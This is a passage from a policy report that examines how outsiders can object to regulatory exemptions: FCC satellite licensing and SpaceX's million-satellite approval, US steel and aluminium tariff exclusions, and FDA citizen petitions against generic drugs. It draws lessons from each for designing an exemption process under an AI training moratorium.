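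| Applications that comply with the rules | Reviewed individually | Presumed to be in the public interest |

The FCC had proposed a period of only seven days for simple applications. It dropped that proposal but rejected requests from several satellite and phone companies to keep the 30-day period. Iridium, a satellite operator, argued that the change would save two or three weeks at most, and that people who had not finished studying an application would object just to preserve their rights. The FCC replied that two or three weeks matter when thousands of applications arrive every year, and that objectors usually file at the last minute however long they have. Anyone who needs more time because an application is complex can ask for it.

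Abolishing informal objections may exclude more people than the shorter deadline. Under Part 25, a filing that did not meet the formal requirements still counted as an informal objection, and staff had to deal with it before they decided. The FCC said this often slowed the review. In broadcasting, any person can still object informally by signed letter at any time before the decision, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for filing informal objections* explains.

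Part 100 has no such fallback. Under its new section 100.133, petitions, objections and even comments must contain facts showing that the filer is a party in interest. Read literally, this would exclude a university researcher who had found an error in an application but had nothing at stake. The FCC may apply the rule less strictly, because elsewhere the order refers simply to "interested parties". Drafters of rules for AI exemptions should decide deliberately whether to admit such researchers, since they are the most likely of the three outsiders to notice a technical mistake.

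Dropping the affidavit requirement makes filing easier for everyone, including people acting in bad faith. Lawyers who sign a filing still certify under the FCC's general rules that they are not filing it for delay.

The change that probably affects outcomes most is that the FCC now presumes a satellite operator should have its licence if the operator certifies that it meets a list of requirements. Objectors do best if they can point to a broken rule or a false certification, or if the application falls into one of seven categories for closer review, such as requests to waive a rule and foreign ownership. The FCC also limits what it will consider mainly to interference, efficient use of frequencies, orbital debris and foreign ownership, so even a well-founded objection on another subject has little chance.

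A presumption of this kind depends on the quality of the rules behind it. The FCC has decades of experience with radio interference and can write down what is acceptable. Nobody can yet write rules that reliably identify safe AI models, so a "default to yes" for exemptions would allow unsafe models that the rules failed to cover.

The order also sets different rules depending on whether officials can correct a mistake later. Operators of earth stations that already have an approved ownership form and want no waiver may begin transmitting as soon as the FCC publishes their application, before anyone has had time to object. They must not interfere with others and cannot claim protection from interference. The FCC accepts this because it can intervene later, whereas errors with satellites "may be difficult to remedy post-launch". An AI training run is more like a satellite launch in this respect,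 because nobody can recall a model once it has been copied.

If the FCC has not decided within 60 days of the comment period, it must explain why to the applicant, but not to objectors. *Ground Control to Major Reform*, a law-firm briefing (Perry and Goel, 2026), predicts that straightforward applications will become much easier, while difficult ones will stay difficult. At the end of July 2026, the FCC had not set a date for the new rules to take effect. Pending applications generally stay under the old rules, including SpaceX's plan for data centres in orbit, which drew petitions from competitors and astronomers.

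Part 100 also extends most satellite licences to 20 years. The viewers in Jackson could challenge WLBT in 1964 because broadcasters then had to renew their licences every three years. A satellite operator with a 20-year licence can change much of its equipment just by giving notice, and an outsider who discovers a problem in the third year must wait another 17 years for a renewal to oppose.

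## SpaceX's orbital data centres: petitions by Amazon, Viasat and astronomers

On 25 November 2026 the FCC allowed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to launch up to one million satellites carrying computers for AI, a network SpaceX calls Starmind. About 17,000 satellites orbit the Earth today, so Starmind could increase the total almost sixtyfold. The FCC rejected three petitions to deny the application, filed by two competitors and a society of astronomers. Its chairman had publicly criticised one of the petitioners while the case was pending, so the dispute is also a test of what outsiders can achieve when the head of the agency deciding a case wants the project to go ahead.

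### Three petitions in thirty days

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice of 4 February, gave outsiders until 6 March to petition or comment. SpaceX had until 16 March to respond, and replies were due by 23 March. The FCC did not adopt Part 100's shorter deadlines until July, too late to affect this case.

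Amazon petitioned through Kuiper Systems, the subsidiary that runs its satellite broadband network, Amazon Leo. The other petitioners were Viasat, a satellite communications company, and the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main organisation of professional astronomers in the United States. NASA, Amazon's sister company Blue Origin and many members of the public sent comments. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, filed a separate petition asking the FCC to review the environmental effects of orbital data centre projects or, alternatively, to treat the filing as a petition to deny.

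The petitioners' standing, meaning their right to file, seems to have played little part. None of the five parts of SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) is about it, and press reports of the decision mention no ruling on it.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon Leo (2026) argued that the application was incomplete, which is a reason to dismiss it under the FCC's rules. SpaceX had given orbital and radio details for three satellites, or 0.0003% of the network. It had not stated how many orbital planes it would use, how many satellites each would hold or how big the satellites would be. The satellites would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, with a margin of 100 kilometres at either end, which covers nearly all of low Earth orbit. The technical description was just over three pages long, about half the length of SpaceX's requests for waivers.

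Amazon also found no assessment of the risk of collision with other operators' satellites in similar orbits, although SpaceX had closely checked such assessments when rivals submitted them. The FCC expects operators to dispose of their satellites with 99% reliability. SpaceX listed several disposal methods without explaining which it would use where. Amazon calculated that even at 99% reliability, SpaceX would fail to dispose of 10,000 satellites safely, more than three times the number in Amazon's planned network.

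Amazon called the plan speculative. SpaceX asked for "up to" a million satellites and wanted the FCC to waive the deadlines for launching them and the bond that an operator forfeits if it fails to launch. Ten days before applying, SpaceX had told the FCC in a separate proceeding that such bonds should be large enough to deter speculative applications. Amazon concluded that SpaceX either wanted publicity or was trying to reserve orbits that it might never use, while every other operator had to plan around them.

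Amazon profits if SpaceX has to wait, but most of these points were easy to check because the FCC could compare the application with its published list of required information. Amazon's request was also modest. It wanted the FCC to dismiss the application and let SpaceX file again with a full plan.

### SpaceX's reply

SpaceX pointed out that Amazon had called the network both unlikely to be built and a threat to competition. Both can be true, because a licence can inconvenience other operators before its holder launches anything. SpaceX added that it sought no exclusive right to any orbit or frequency and would communicate almost entirely by laser, which causes no radio interference.

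On congestion, SpaceX calculated that the network would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres, counting a tube one kilometre wide around each orbital path. But in SpaceX's own representative layout, some of those paths each hold 11,131 satellites, or about one every four kilometres, so satellites can be close together even though the network takes up a small share of the volume.

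According to SpaceX's summary, Viasat raised concerns about congestion, interference and monopoly. SpaceX said the FCC had rejected all of these arguments before and that Viasat offered no new evidence. It urged the FCC to ignore further submissions from Viasat until the agency had cancelled Viasat's own licences, alleging that Viasat had used certain frequencies without permission for over seven years.

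That allegation, true or not, had no bearing on whether a million satellites would be safe. A company takes a risk when it files a complaint with an agency that it depends on for its own licences, and an AI developer with exemptions of its own would face the same risk. NGOs and university researchers risk less by complaining.

NASA had raised disposal, debris and collisions too. SpaceX thanked it for "constructive input" and offered to share detailed deployment schedules.

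### How the FCC answered each objection

The order, numbered DA 26-1273, granted the licence with conditions. The table sets the main objections beside the FCC's answers, as press reports describe them:

| Objection | Raised by | FCC's answer | Related condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing technical detail | Amazon | Rejected on substance, except on disposal above 600 km, which it deferred | A further application before any satellite goes above 600 km |
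| Collisions and debris | Amazon, Viasat | Rejected on substance below 600 km, left open above | Reports on close approaches every six months |
| A speculative plan that ties up orbits | Amazon | Rejected on substance | Launch deadlines between 2033 and 2040 |
| Radio interference | Amazon, Viasat | Rejected on substance | No harmful interference, and coordination with federal agencies |
| Harm to optical astronomy | AAS | SpaceX's promise to coordinate is sufficient | None |
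| Environmental effects | Earthjustice and others | Outside the FCC's authority | None |

The condition on debris may matter most. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres. Before deploying satellites any higher, SpaceX must apply to modify the licence and submit a final plan.

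SpaceX had also asked to move old satellites from above 600 kilometres into distant orbits around the Earth or the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC deferred that request, as *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence* (2026) also reports. HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* says this was because SpaceX had not supplied enough information to assess it. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its headline wrongly mentions OneWeb, another company, but its account fits the condition that IBTimes UK describes.

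Amazon had made much the same complaint about disposal. In the layout SpaceX gave in March, all 998,240 satellites would fly at 686 kilometres or higher. If SpaceX keeps that layout, it cannot put any of them into their working orbits until it files the second application. Outsiders could normally petition against that application too, although by then they might have only 15 days to do so under Part 100.

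Amazon's petition put a detailed list of the gaps on the public record eight months before the decision, but it may not have led to the condition. NASA had raised the same subjects, and FCC staff could have found the gap by checking the application against their own rules.

The launch deadlines do less to address Amazon's objection. SpaceX must have one satellite in operation by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or lose the authorisation. That gives it 12 years to launch half the network and 14 to finish, whereas the FCC's ordinary rules allow six and nine. SpaceX can also hold the licence for seven years with nothing in orbit, which is close to what Amazon had feared.

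The licence is narrower than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* says it covers backup radio links and emergency control signals, on frequencies where SpaceX must not cause harmful interference. The highest permitted orbit is 1,002 kilometres, about half the height SpaceX first requested. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* says SpaceX promised to test satellites at low altitude before moving them higher.

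### A promise in place of a condition

The American Astronomical Society (AAS) argued that Starmind would damage observatories built with public money. It said the satellites would be larger and brighter than earlier ones and would stay visible for more of the night. Heat from the computers would brighten the infrared sky, and radio emissions would disturb radio telescopes. SpaceX replied that it aimed to make the satellites as faint as astronomy organisations recommend and had begun talks with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds many observatories. In its reply comments, the AAS said that nothing in SpaceX's answer resolved its concerns.

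The FCC considered SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with NSF sufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The astronomers object that the licence does not formally require coordination. If SpaceX stopped coordinating with NSF, the astronomers would have no breach of the licence to report. The technical body under an AI moratorium could create the same weakness if it accepted a developer's assurance that its medical model would never leave one facility but did not make that a term of the exemption.

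### Objections outside the agency's authority

The FCC did not address the substance of the environmental objections. Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites* quotes the order as dismissing "topics over which the Commission has no authority". WBJB's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, an Associated Press story, gives environmental concerns as an example. Crisolago also applies the phrase to astronomy, which is hard to reconcile with the finding on NSF, though the FCC may have treated radio interference and satellite brightness differently.

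The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. In *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026), Jan Hasselman of Earthjustice says the FCC "ignored the law" by approving Starmind without a review. Critics worry about pollution from launches and satellites burning up, and about the effects of light on wildlife. SpaceX had argued that the Act does not apply to activities in space, and that other agencies, including NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, already assess launches.

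On 30 September, eight weeks before it decided the case, the FCC moved to settle the question by voting to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The exemption covers NEPA reviews, according to the headline of SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). The FCC had first proposed the exemption in 2025, so it did not create it for Starmind, but SpaceX had supported the proposal and relied on the same reasoning in its reply to the petitioners.

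A body that sets its own remit can therefore dismiss a whole class of complaints without examining any of them. The FCC defended the short list of subjects it considers under Part 100 by tracing each to a power that Congress had given it. Such a list is reasonable, because a radio regulator has no special knowledge of atmospheric chemistry. The AAS replied that no other licensing agency was in a position to consider optical and infrared astronomy, so if the FCC declined, nobody would. The drafters of an AI moratorium could avoid this by writing the subjects that the deciding body must consider into the agreement itself, where the body cannot remove them.

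### The chairman's post

On 11 March, five days after Amazon filed its petition, FCC chairman Brendan Carr answered it on X. He wrote that Amazon ought to worry about its own next launch deadline, which it would miss by about 1,000 satellites, rather than petition against companies that were putting thousands of satellites in orbit. SpaceX quoted the post as evidence against Amazon in its formal reply five days later. Crisolago later wrote that Carr had "shot down" the petition, although the FCC did not rule on it for another eight months.

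Carr was right that Amazon was behind schedule. That might be a reason to doubt Amazon's opinion of how fast others can launch, but it has no bearing on whether SpaceX had described its orbits. In *Sanders Brothers*, the Supreme Court distinguished a competitor's motive for complaining from the legal errors it might expose, and Carr's post dealt only with Amazon.

US law sets some limit on such comments. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit overturned a Federal Trade Commission order, partly because the commission's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case while it was pending. Carr's post would be a weaker ground for a challenge, because it criticised the petitioner rather than judging the evidence, and because FCC staff issued the order under authority delegated by the commissioners. But Carr leads the agency, and when its staff approved Starmind he announced that America was "leading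 the world into the era of super intelligence".

One approval cannot establish that the petitions never had a chance, because a neutral agency might also have granted a licence with conditions like these. The FCC's treatment of Amazon's own request is better evidence of what it favours.

### SpaceX against Amazon's deadline waiver

Amazon has permission for 3,232 broadband satellites and had to launch half of them by 30 July 2026. After a redesign and repeated launch delays, it had 331 in orbit in early June. It asked the FCC to waive the deadline. SpaceX opposed the request, so in this case SpaceX was the rival objecting to another firm's exemption.

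The FCC granted the waiver on 5 June and kept the final deadline of July 2029. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026) reports that the FCC added a condition in response to SpaceX's complaints. Satellites launched after 30 July lose their priority, so Amazon must reach agreements with existing systems to prevent interference before it can operate them. Amazon regains priority once half the network is in operation, or at the latest 15 to 20 months after the missed deadline. The FCC refused SpaceX's request to make the loss of priority permanent.

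Each company had demanded strict deadlines for the other and leniency for itself. The FCC was lenient to both. This is better explained by the FCC wanting more satellites in orbit, whoever owns them, than by it simply doing what SpaceX wants. Either way, a petitioner would face much the same difficulty, because the agency starts from the view that the applicant should go ahead.

The waiver also shows a useful way to respond to a rival's complaint. The FCC granted Amazon's request but temporarily took away the advantage Amazon would otherwise have kept despite missing the deadline. If a rival AI company complained that the medical model would double as a general-purpose product, the technical body could likewise allow the training but ban the developer from selling the model for non-medical uses.

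### Reflect Orbital and the route to court

The astronomers had lost a similar case in the summer. Reflect Orbital, a start-up, wants to sell "sunlight on demand" by reflecting it down from as many as 50,000 satellites. It applied to launch one test satellite, and the AAS petitioned against it. The FCC (2026) granted the licence with conditions. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the AAS was dismayed that the FCC had not required a formal coordination agreement with NSF, as it had earlier required of operators including SpaceX. Four months later, the Starmind licence also omitted this requirement, which the same objection had once led the FCC to impose.

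DarkSky, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the full Commission to review the Reflect Orbital licence, and the request was apparently still undecided in early December 2026. FCC staff issued that licence too, and US law requires anyone who contests a staff decision to go to the commissioners before going to court. The rule lets an agency correct its staff, but it also sends the challenger back to the same institution. The licence normally stays in force while the review is pending.

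Opponents of Starmind can appeal in the same way. They have 30 days from the decision, until late December, to ask the commissioners to review it. Press reports up to 3 December mentioned no appeal. Carr, who publicly welcomed the licence, would be among those deciding. The challengers could go to the D.C. Circuit only after that review.

Astronomers should have less trouble with standing there than NRDC had over methyl bromide. DarkSky, under its former name, the International Dark-Sky Association, had challenged an earlier SpaceX licence, and the court heard the case in 2024. Two members, one an astronomy professor, declared that the satellites would probably spoil their view of the night sky, and the court accepted that as an injury, Courthouse News reported. The association lost on the merits because it did not convince the judges that the FCC had acted unreasonably in doing no environmental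 analysis.

Judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgement, so the FCC's findings on debris would be hard to attack in a new case. But since another 2024 ruling, by the Supreme Court, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FCC's claim that it has no authority over environmental effects rests partly on such a reading, so the environmental objection, which the agency declined to consider, may have the best chance in court.

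## US steel and aluminium tariff exclusions: objections by domestic producers

From 2018 to 2025, American metal producers could object to any importer's request for an exemption from US steel and aluminium tariffs. Some companies filed thousands of objections. The Commerce Department received more than 30,000 in the first 20 months, compared with the three petitions the FCC received to deny Starmind.

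In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The aim was to keep American plants running at 80% of capacity. Companies that used the metal in the United States could ask the Commerce Department for an exclusion, which exempted a particular product from the tariff.

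An importer denied an exclusion could still pay the tariff and bring the metal in, but a developer denied an exemption from an AI moratorium cannot train at all. A successful objection would therefore be worth much more to the developer's rivals.

### From request to decision

Two parts of the department shared the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran the process and took the decisions, and the International Trade Administration (ITA) evaluated contested requests. The steps and deadlines appear in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), an audit by the department's internal watchdog:

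| Step | Who acted | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for errors and a correct tariff code | BIS and the customs service | No limit |
| Objection | US metal producers | 30 days |
| Rebuttal | Importer | 7 days |
| Reply to the rebuttal | Objector | 7 days |
| Evaluation, if anyone had objected | ITA | 30 days |
| Decision | BIS | 30 days |

A contested request was supposed to take 106 days, including one day each to approve the rebuttal and the reply. Importers could not formally answer an objection until September 2018, when a second set of rules added the rebuttal and the reply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2023) gives the purpose of those rules as more "transparency, fairness, and efficiency".

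If nobody objected, BIS approved the request unless the tariff code was wrong or the product raised a security concern. An exclusion normally lasted a year or until the importer had used up the approved quantity. Importers whose requests were approved could reclaim tariffs they had paid while waiting, which reduced the harm from delay. The rules provided no appeal within the department.

### What an objector had to show

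Commerce could grant an exclusion if American producers did not make the product in a sufficient and reasonably available amount, or did not make it well enough. "Reasonably available" meant within eight weeks. Commerce could also grant one for a specific national security reason, but by August 2021 it had never decided a request on that ground.

Producers had to state on the objection form whether they made the same product, or a close substitute, in their own American plant, or could start within eight weeks. They also had to give the plant's location, its capacity, how much of that capacity was in use, and the number of days they would need after a firm order. They certified that their answers were correct, and deliberately making a false statement was a crime.

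As with methyl bromide, the test was whether the applicant needed the exemption. If an AI moratorium allowed a new medical model only when no existing model could do the job, every company with a medical model on sale would have a reason to object and could argue that its own model was good enough. The deciding body would then have to find out whether that was true.

### Thirty thousand objections

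Commerce had ten days to set up the process. It planned for 4,500 requests and 1,500 objections. By November 2019 importers had filed more than 106,000 requests on the original website, and BIS had rejected over 19,000 of them for errors. According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the requests that passed screening fared as follows:

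| To November 2019 | Steel | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted for review | 75,026 | 10,809 |
| Requests that drew an objection | 27% | 25% |
| Objections filed | 28,400 | 4,624 |
| Companies that objected | 95 | 23 |
| Share of objections from the five busiest objectors | 49% | 87% |
| Denied after an objection | 82% | 47% |
| Denied without an objection | 14% | 7% |

The five busiest steel objectors filed an average of almost 2,800 objections each. Five of the 883 importers that requested steel exclusions filed 29% of the requests.

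Part of this volume came from the rules, which limited each request to a single product, so a company that needed one kind of pipe in several sizes might have to file several times. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Commerce should have exempted whole categories of products in advance, and blamed errors and delays on short staffing and high turnover among evaluators.

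### How much an objection reduced the chances

The Inspector General's audit, which ends in June 2019, found that importers won 82% of uncontested requests and 16% of contested ones. That gap overstates the effect of objections, because some contested requests would have failed anyway, for example because the importer had given the wrong tariff code. In the early period, Commerce often discovered such errors only at the end of the process.

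GAO's counts make it possible to separate these cases for steel. Commerce treated a product as unavailable in the United States if no producer objected, so refusals on the ground of domestic supply should all have come from contested requests. On that assumption, the 13,862 contested steel requests that Commerce had decided by November 2019 divide like this:

- approved in full or in part: 18%
- denied only for a technical error: 13%
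- denied both for a technical error and because an American producer could supply the product: 26%
- denied only because an American producer could supply the product: 43%

An objection was therefore the only reason for refusal in slightly more than two-fifths of the contested cases, which is still a large effect for a form filled in by a competitor. Domestic supply was an even more common reason for later refusals. Commerce gave it for 22,482 of the 25,915 denials on its new website between June 2019 and December 2020.

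### The queue

Triplett (2018) reported in the trade publication Steel Market Update that Commerce had received 49,301 exclusion requests by the end of October 2018 and decided 34% of them. Three senators asked GAO to investigate. *One Year Later* (2019), a review of the first year by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, found that contested requests were the ones that consistently missed their deadlines.

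By June 2019, Commerce had decided 96% of contested requests late, compared with a third of uncontested ones. Contested requests took an average of 270 days from online posting to decision, more than two and a half times the target. By November, the backlog had reached about 28,000 requests, and Commerce had taken more than a year to make each of 841 decisions.

The new website and extra staff helped considerably. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) covers the two years to June 2021, at the end of which none of the 17,064 pending requests was overdue. Requests took about 45 days on average if uncontested and 143 if contested, and Commerce still missed its own time guidelines for more than a third of the contested ones. Objections also became slightly more common, and were filed against 31% of the requests decided.

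Even after the department had fixed its worst problems, requests with a single objection took an extra 98 days. Some of this was the time allowed for objections, rebuttals and evaluation. If an AI company could delay a competitor's project by three months by filing an objection, doing so would often be worthwhile even with no prospect of winning.

### The case that objectors were telling the truth

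Commerce considered the low approval rate a sign that the system worked. It told the Inspector General that the tariffs were meant to move orders to American mills, so objections "represent a success of the President's remedy". On this view, contested requests failed more often because a producer had given Commerce the information it needed.

Some of the data fit this account. Producers did not object to about three-quarters of requests. Their objections were concentrated in a few products. Nearly half of the steel objections concerned pipes, tubes and hollow profiles, and 80% of the aluminium objections concerned plate, sheet and strip. Companies objecting to imports of what they make would show this concentration, but so would companies protecting their main markets.

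Commerce granted 53% of contested aluminium exclusion requests, so it did not treat every objection as decisive. The Inspector General did not establish that any particular objector had lied.

### The case that nobody checked

Commerce relied entirely on what the two sides wrote. It didn't confirm that a producer could supply the quantity it promised, or that an importer needed the quantity it asked for. Officials told GAO that it would be inappropriate for them to tell a company how much it could supply, and later that they lacked the resources to check.

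The Inspector General examined 115 contested cases, 100 chosen at random and 15 selected for risk. In 47 of them, or 41%, ITA had recommended denial although the objector had left out required information or given an incomplete answer. The main faults overlapped:

- In 41 cases the objector had not provided its plant's capacity or the share in use.
- In 37 cases the objector's papers contradicted each other about whether it could meet the eight-week limit.
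- In 67 cases ITA had not recorded why it believed that American supply was sufficient.

ITA replied that total plant capacity is a poor guide to whether a mill can fill a particular order, and that BIS had asked about it on the form for statistical purposes. The point about capacity is reasonable, but it leaves ITA with even less evidence for its conclusion. The auditors did not extend their results to all 9,282 contested cases because the requests differed too much.

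One importer submitted emails in which the objecting US producer admitted that it could not make seamless pipe to the required specification. The producer then said that it could, and the International Trade Administration (ITA) recommended denying all three of the importer's requests without recording why it believed the later statement. Another company was denied two exclusion requests for tinplate, the coated steel used in food cans, while the American supplier's product was still in trials. The company said it then paid more than $40 million in tariffs. After being denied an exclusion, a third importer asked the objector for price quotes and got no answer.

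In at least one disputed case, ITA had a plausible defence. An importer produced a quotation that put the objector's manufacturing time at 15 to 19 weeks, but had blacked out so much of it that ITA found it unpersuasive.

GAO checked how Commerce had applied the eight-week rule across all the requests on file. Commerce had denied 222 requests even though every objector said it needed more than eight weeks, and another 6,548 even though the objector indicated that it might need more. Officials explained that they allowed objectors extra time when the foreign supplier would also be slow. This policy was sensible, but the published rules did not mention it until December 2020.

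The workload made checking difficult. ITA completed about 1,300 recommendations a month with contracts for 51 analysts, or roughly one per analyst per working day. Its specialists were not allowed to ask either side for missing information. ITA defended the ban as the only fair way to treat so many applicants and said importers were responsible for putting everything in their first request.

Both accounts are true of some cases, but the available data cannot show how common each is, because nobody later checked how many objectors could supply the metal. The department's method would have produced a low approval rate whether or not the objectors were honest. Objectors also risked little, because prosecutors would have had to prove a deliberate lie and producers had no duty to sell the metal they said they could supply.

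Commerce could have made objections binding by granting the exclusion whenever the producer that objected failed to deliver the metal. A body that decides on AI exemptions could more easily test a rival's claim that its existing model can do the job. It could run that model on the applicant's own test problems, which might take only days, and publish the score.

### Meetings without minutes

Some producers also had other ways to reach the officials who decided on requests. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested parties from March 2018 to March 2019. None had an official record of the discussion, although some parties had planned to bring up pending requests. The specialists evaluating the evidence were banned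 from asking questions, but other officials held these conversations.

The Inspector General found that BIS changed one of its criteria for screening requests within days of a message from an objector, apparently without consulting any importers. The change was likely to make BIS reject more requests. BIS also reconsidered several exclusions it had already approved and published, at an objector's request. The Inspector General had no evidence that BIS withdrew or altered any of these exclusions, and the later audit detected no fraud or illegal acts.

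The contacts therefore raise a suspicion of capture without proving it. They also show how a complaint procedure can favour companies that constantly appear before the agency, even when all parties have the same formal rights. The five busiest steel objectors had thousands of cases each, which gave them a strong reason to get to know the officials and ask for changes to the screening rules.

BIS responded in November 2019 by requiring staff to record and publish any communication about the merits of a request and to direct companies to a general mailbox. The Inspector General did not test whether staff complied.

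### Reforms

The most useful change was probably one of the simplest. From July 2018 Commerce stopped sending uncontested requests to ITA, which saved about 30 days on each. The new website followed in June 2019, and new rules in December 2020 made four further changes:

- Importers no longer had to apply for products under 123 tariff codes, because nobody had objected to requests for them.
- An objector had to be able to deliver within eight weeks or, failing that, at least as soon as the importer's foreign supplier, and both sides had to provide evidence of delivery times.
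- An objector that could supply between 10% and 100% of the quantity could block that part of a request, and the importer could get an exclusion for the rest.
- Importers had to certify that they needed the quantity they requested.

Commerce used the record of objections to decide which tariff codes to exempt without individual review, and a moratorium could do the same for types of AI model. If nobody had objected to any of 50 exemptions for weather models, the deciding body could exempt the category. But Commerce made a mistake in its analysis and planned to remove 30 of the 123 exempted codes, some of which covered products that had drawn objections. A lack of objections is also weaker evidence that a model is safe than that no domestic mill makes a product. A mill knows what it makes, whereas outsiders may fail to object to a dangerous model because they know too little about it.

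Applicants, like objectors, could burden the system with unverified claims. Commerce introduced the certification because of complaints that importers were requesting far more metal than they needed. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) reported that importers had used only a small share of the approved quantities, and that BIS had not evaluated whether the certification had helped.

ITA agreed to list its reasons in a new template, which BIS would attach to its decisions, but it refused to consider plant capacity or to let specialists seek more information. Despite the reforms, Commerce was still not verifying producers' claims in 2021, and BIS proposed further revisions in August 2023.

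### From exclusions to inclusions

President Trump ended the exclusion process on 10 February 2025. Commerce stopped considering new requests that day, and the exemptions by tariff code ended on 12 March. Importers could use existing exclusions until these expired or the approved quantity ran out. Trump also raised the aluminium tariff to 25%, and in June he doubled both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

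The procedure that followed instead let American producers and their trade associations ask Commerce to extend the tariffs to more products made from steel or aluminium, such as machinery parts. They could apply in three periods a year. Commerce published the requests, gave everyone else 14 days to comment, and had to decide within 60 days. In August 2025 it added 407 product categories.

Producers, who had once objected to other companies' exemptions, were now applying for a wider tariff. Importers had become the objectors, with less than half as long to object as producers once had. Outsiders who ask for stricter research limits under MIRI's draft treaty would be in a similar position to the producers, but the draft doesn't invite comments from the people whose research would become illegal.

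## Citizen petitions at the US Food and Drug Administration: rivals delaying generic drugs

Almost anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to make or withhold a decision, whereas only American metal producers could object to a tariff exclusion. A company that sells a brand-name drug can petition the FDA not to approve a cheaper copy, known as a generic, and can profit from the delay even if the FDA eventually rejects the petition.

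### A right for any "interested person"

Under 21 CFR 10.30, any "interested person" may ask the FDA to make, change or withdraw a rule or an order, or to act or hold back in any other administrative matter. The petition must state the action requested, the factual and legal grounds, and any environmental effects. If the FDA Commissioner asks, it must also cover economic effects, such as those on prices and competition. A companion rule lets outsiders ask the FDA to postpone an approval it has already decided on.

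The word "interested" seems to exclude hardly anyone. According to *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti's study of petitions against generics, drug companies, universities, doctors and public interest groups all file petitions. The FDA received 174 petitions of all kinds in 2013 and 142 in 2015, most of them about drugs, and it has to address the merits of each one.

### What a month is worth

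Since 1984, generic makers have been able to rely on the brand's clinical trials instead of running their own. They must show that their copy is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the same part of the body at the same rate. Petitions against generics usually argue that the proposed tests cannot establish this, or ask the FDA to require more tests.

While that question is open, the FDA cannot properly approve the drug. It may also hesitate to reject a petition early, because the petitioner can challenge the rejection in court and cause further delay. Carrier and Minniti suggest that this is why the FDA sometimes rejects a petition and approves the generic on the same day.

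Each month of delay is valuable to a brand's owner because generics take sales quickly. A brand typically loses 45% to 90% of its market share in the first year of generic competition. Vancocin, an antibiotic capsule for a serious intestinal infection, had net sales of $288.9 million in 2011, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FTC Files Civil Action Against Shire Subsidiary For Generic Antibiotic Delay*, or about $24 million a month. It lost 70% of its sales within a few months of the first generics. At that rate, each month without generics was worth about $17 million in sales to its owner, ViroPharma.

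### Forty-three filings on Vancocin

Vancocin had no patent or other legal protection against copies, as the law firm Locke Lord (2019) notes, so the bioequivalence test was the main barrier to competitors. Before 2006 the FDA recommended studies in patients, according to Robins Kaplan, another law firm. The agency then indicated that laboratory tests of how the capsule dissolves could be enough. ViroPharma petitioned against the change on 17 March 2006.

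Over the next six years ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits against it, according to *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. Shire ViroPharma Inc., Defendant*, a case summary by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The filings included amendments to the petition and comments on other manufacturers' applications. The FTC called this by far the most that any firm had ever filed about a single drug.

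On 9 April 2012, the FDA rejected most of ViroPharma's petition and approved three generic versions of Vancocin. It wrote that the petition "lacked merit" and was "unsupported", according to *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020), an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute. The reply was 87 pages long, and Karst (2012), whose law firm represented one of the generic makers, wondered in *FDA Denies ViroPharma Citizen Petition and Approves Generic VANCOCIN* whether it was the longest reply to a petition ever.

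The filings probably did not cause all six years of delay. Generic makers began to apply only in 2007, and the FDA needed time to settle which test was good enough. In its announcement of the case, reproduced on a law firm's web page, *VIROPHARMA CHEATED?*, the FTC made the narrower claim that the FDA had finished reviewing one generic by July 2010 but approved none until April 2012. Those 21 months would have been worth about $350 million in sales to ViroPharma, which fits the FTC's allegation that buyers overpaid by hundreds of millions of dollars.

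The FTC also alleged that ViroPharma knew the FDA held back generics while a relevant petition was pending. If a technical body never granted an exemption while a complaint was open, AI companies would soon learn this too.

### Why the FTC's suit failed

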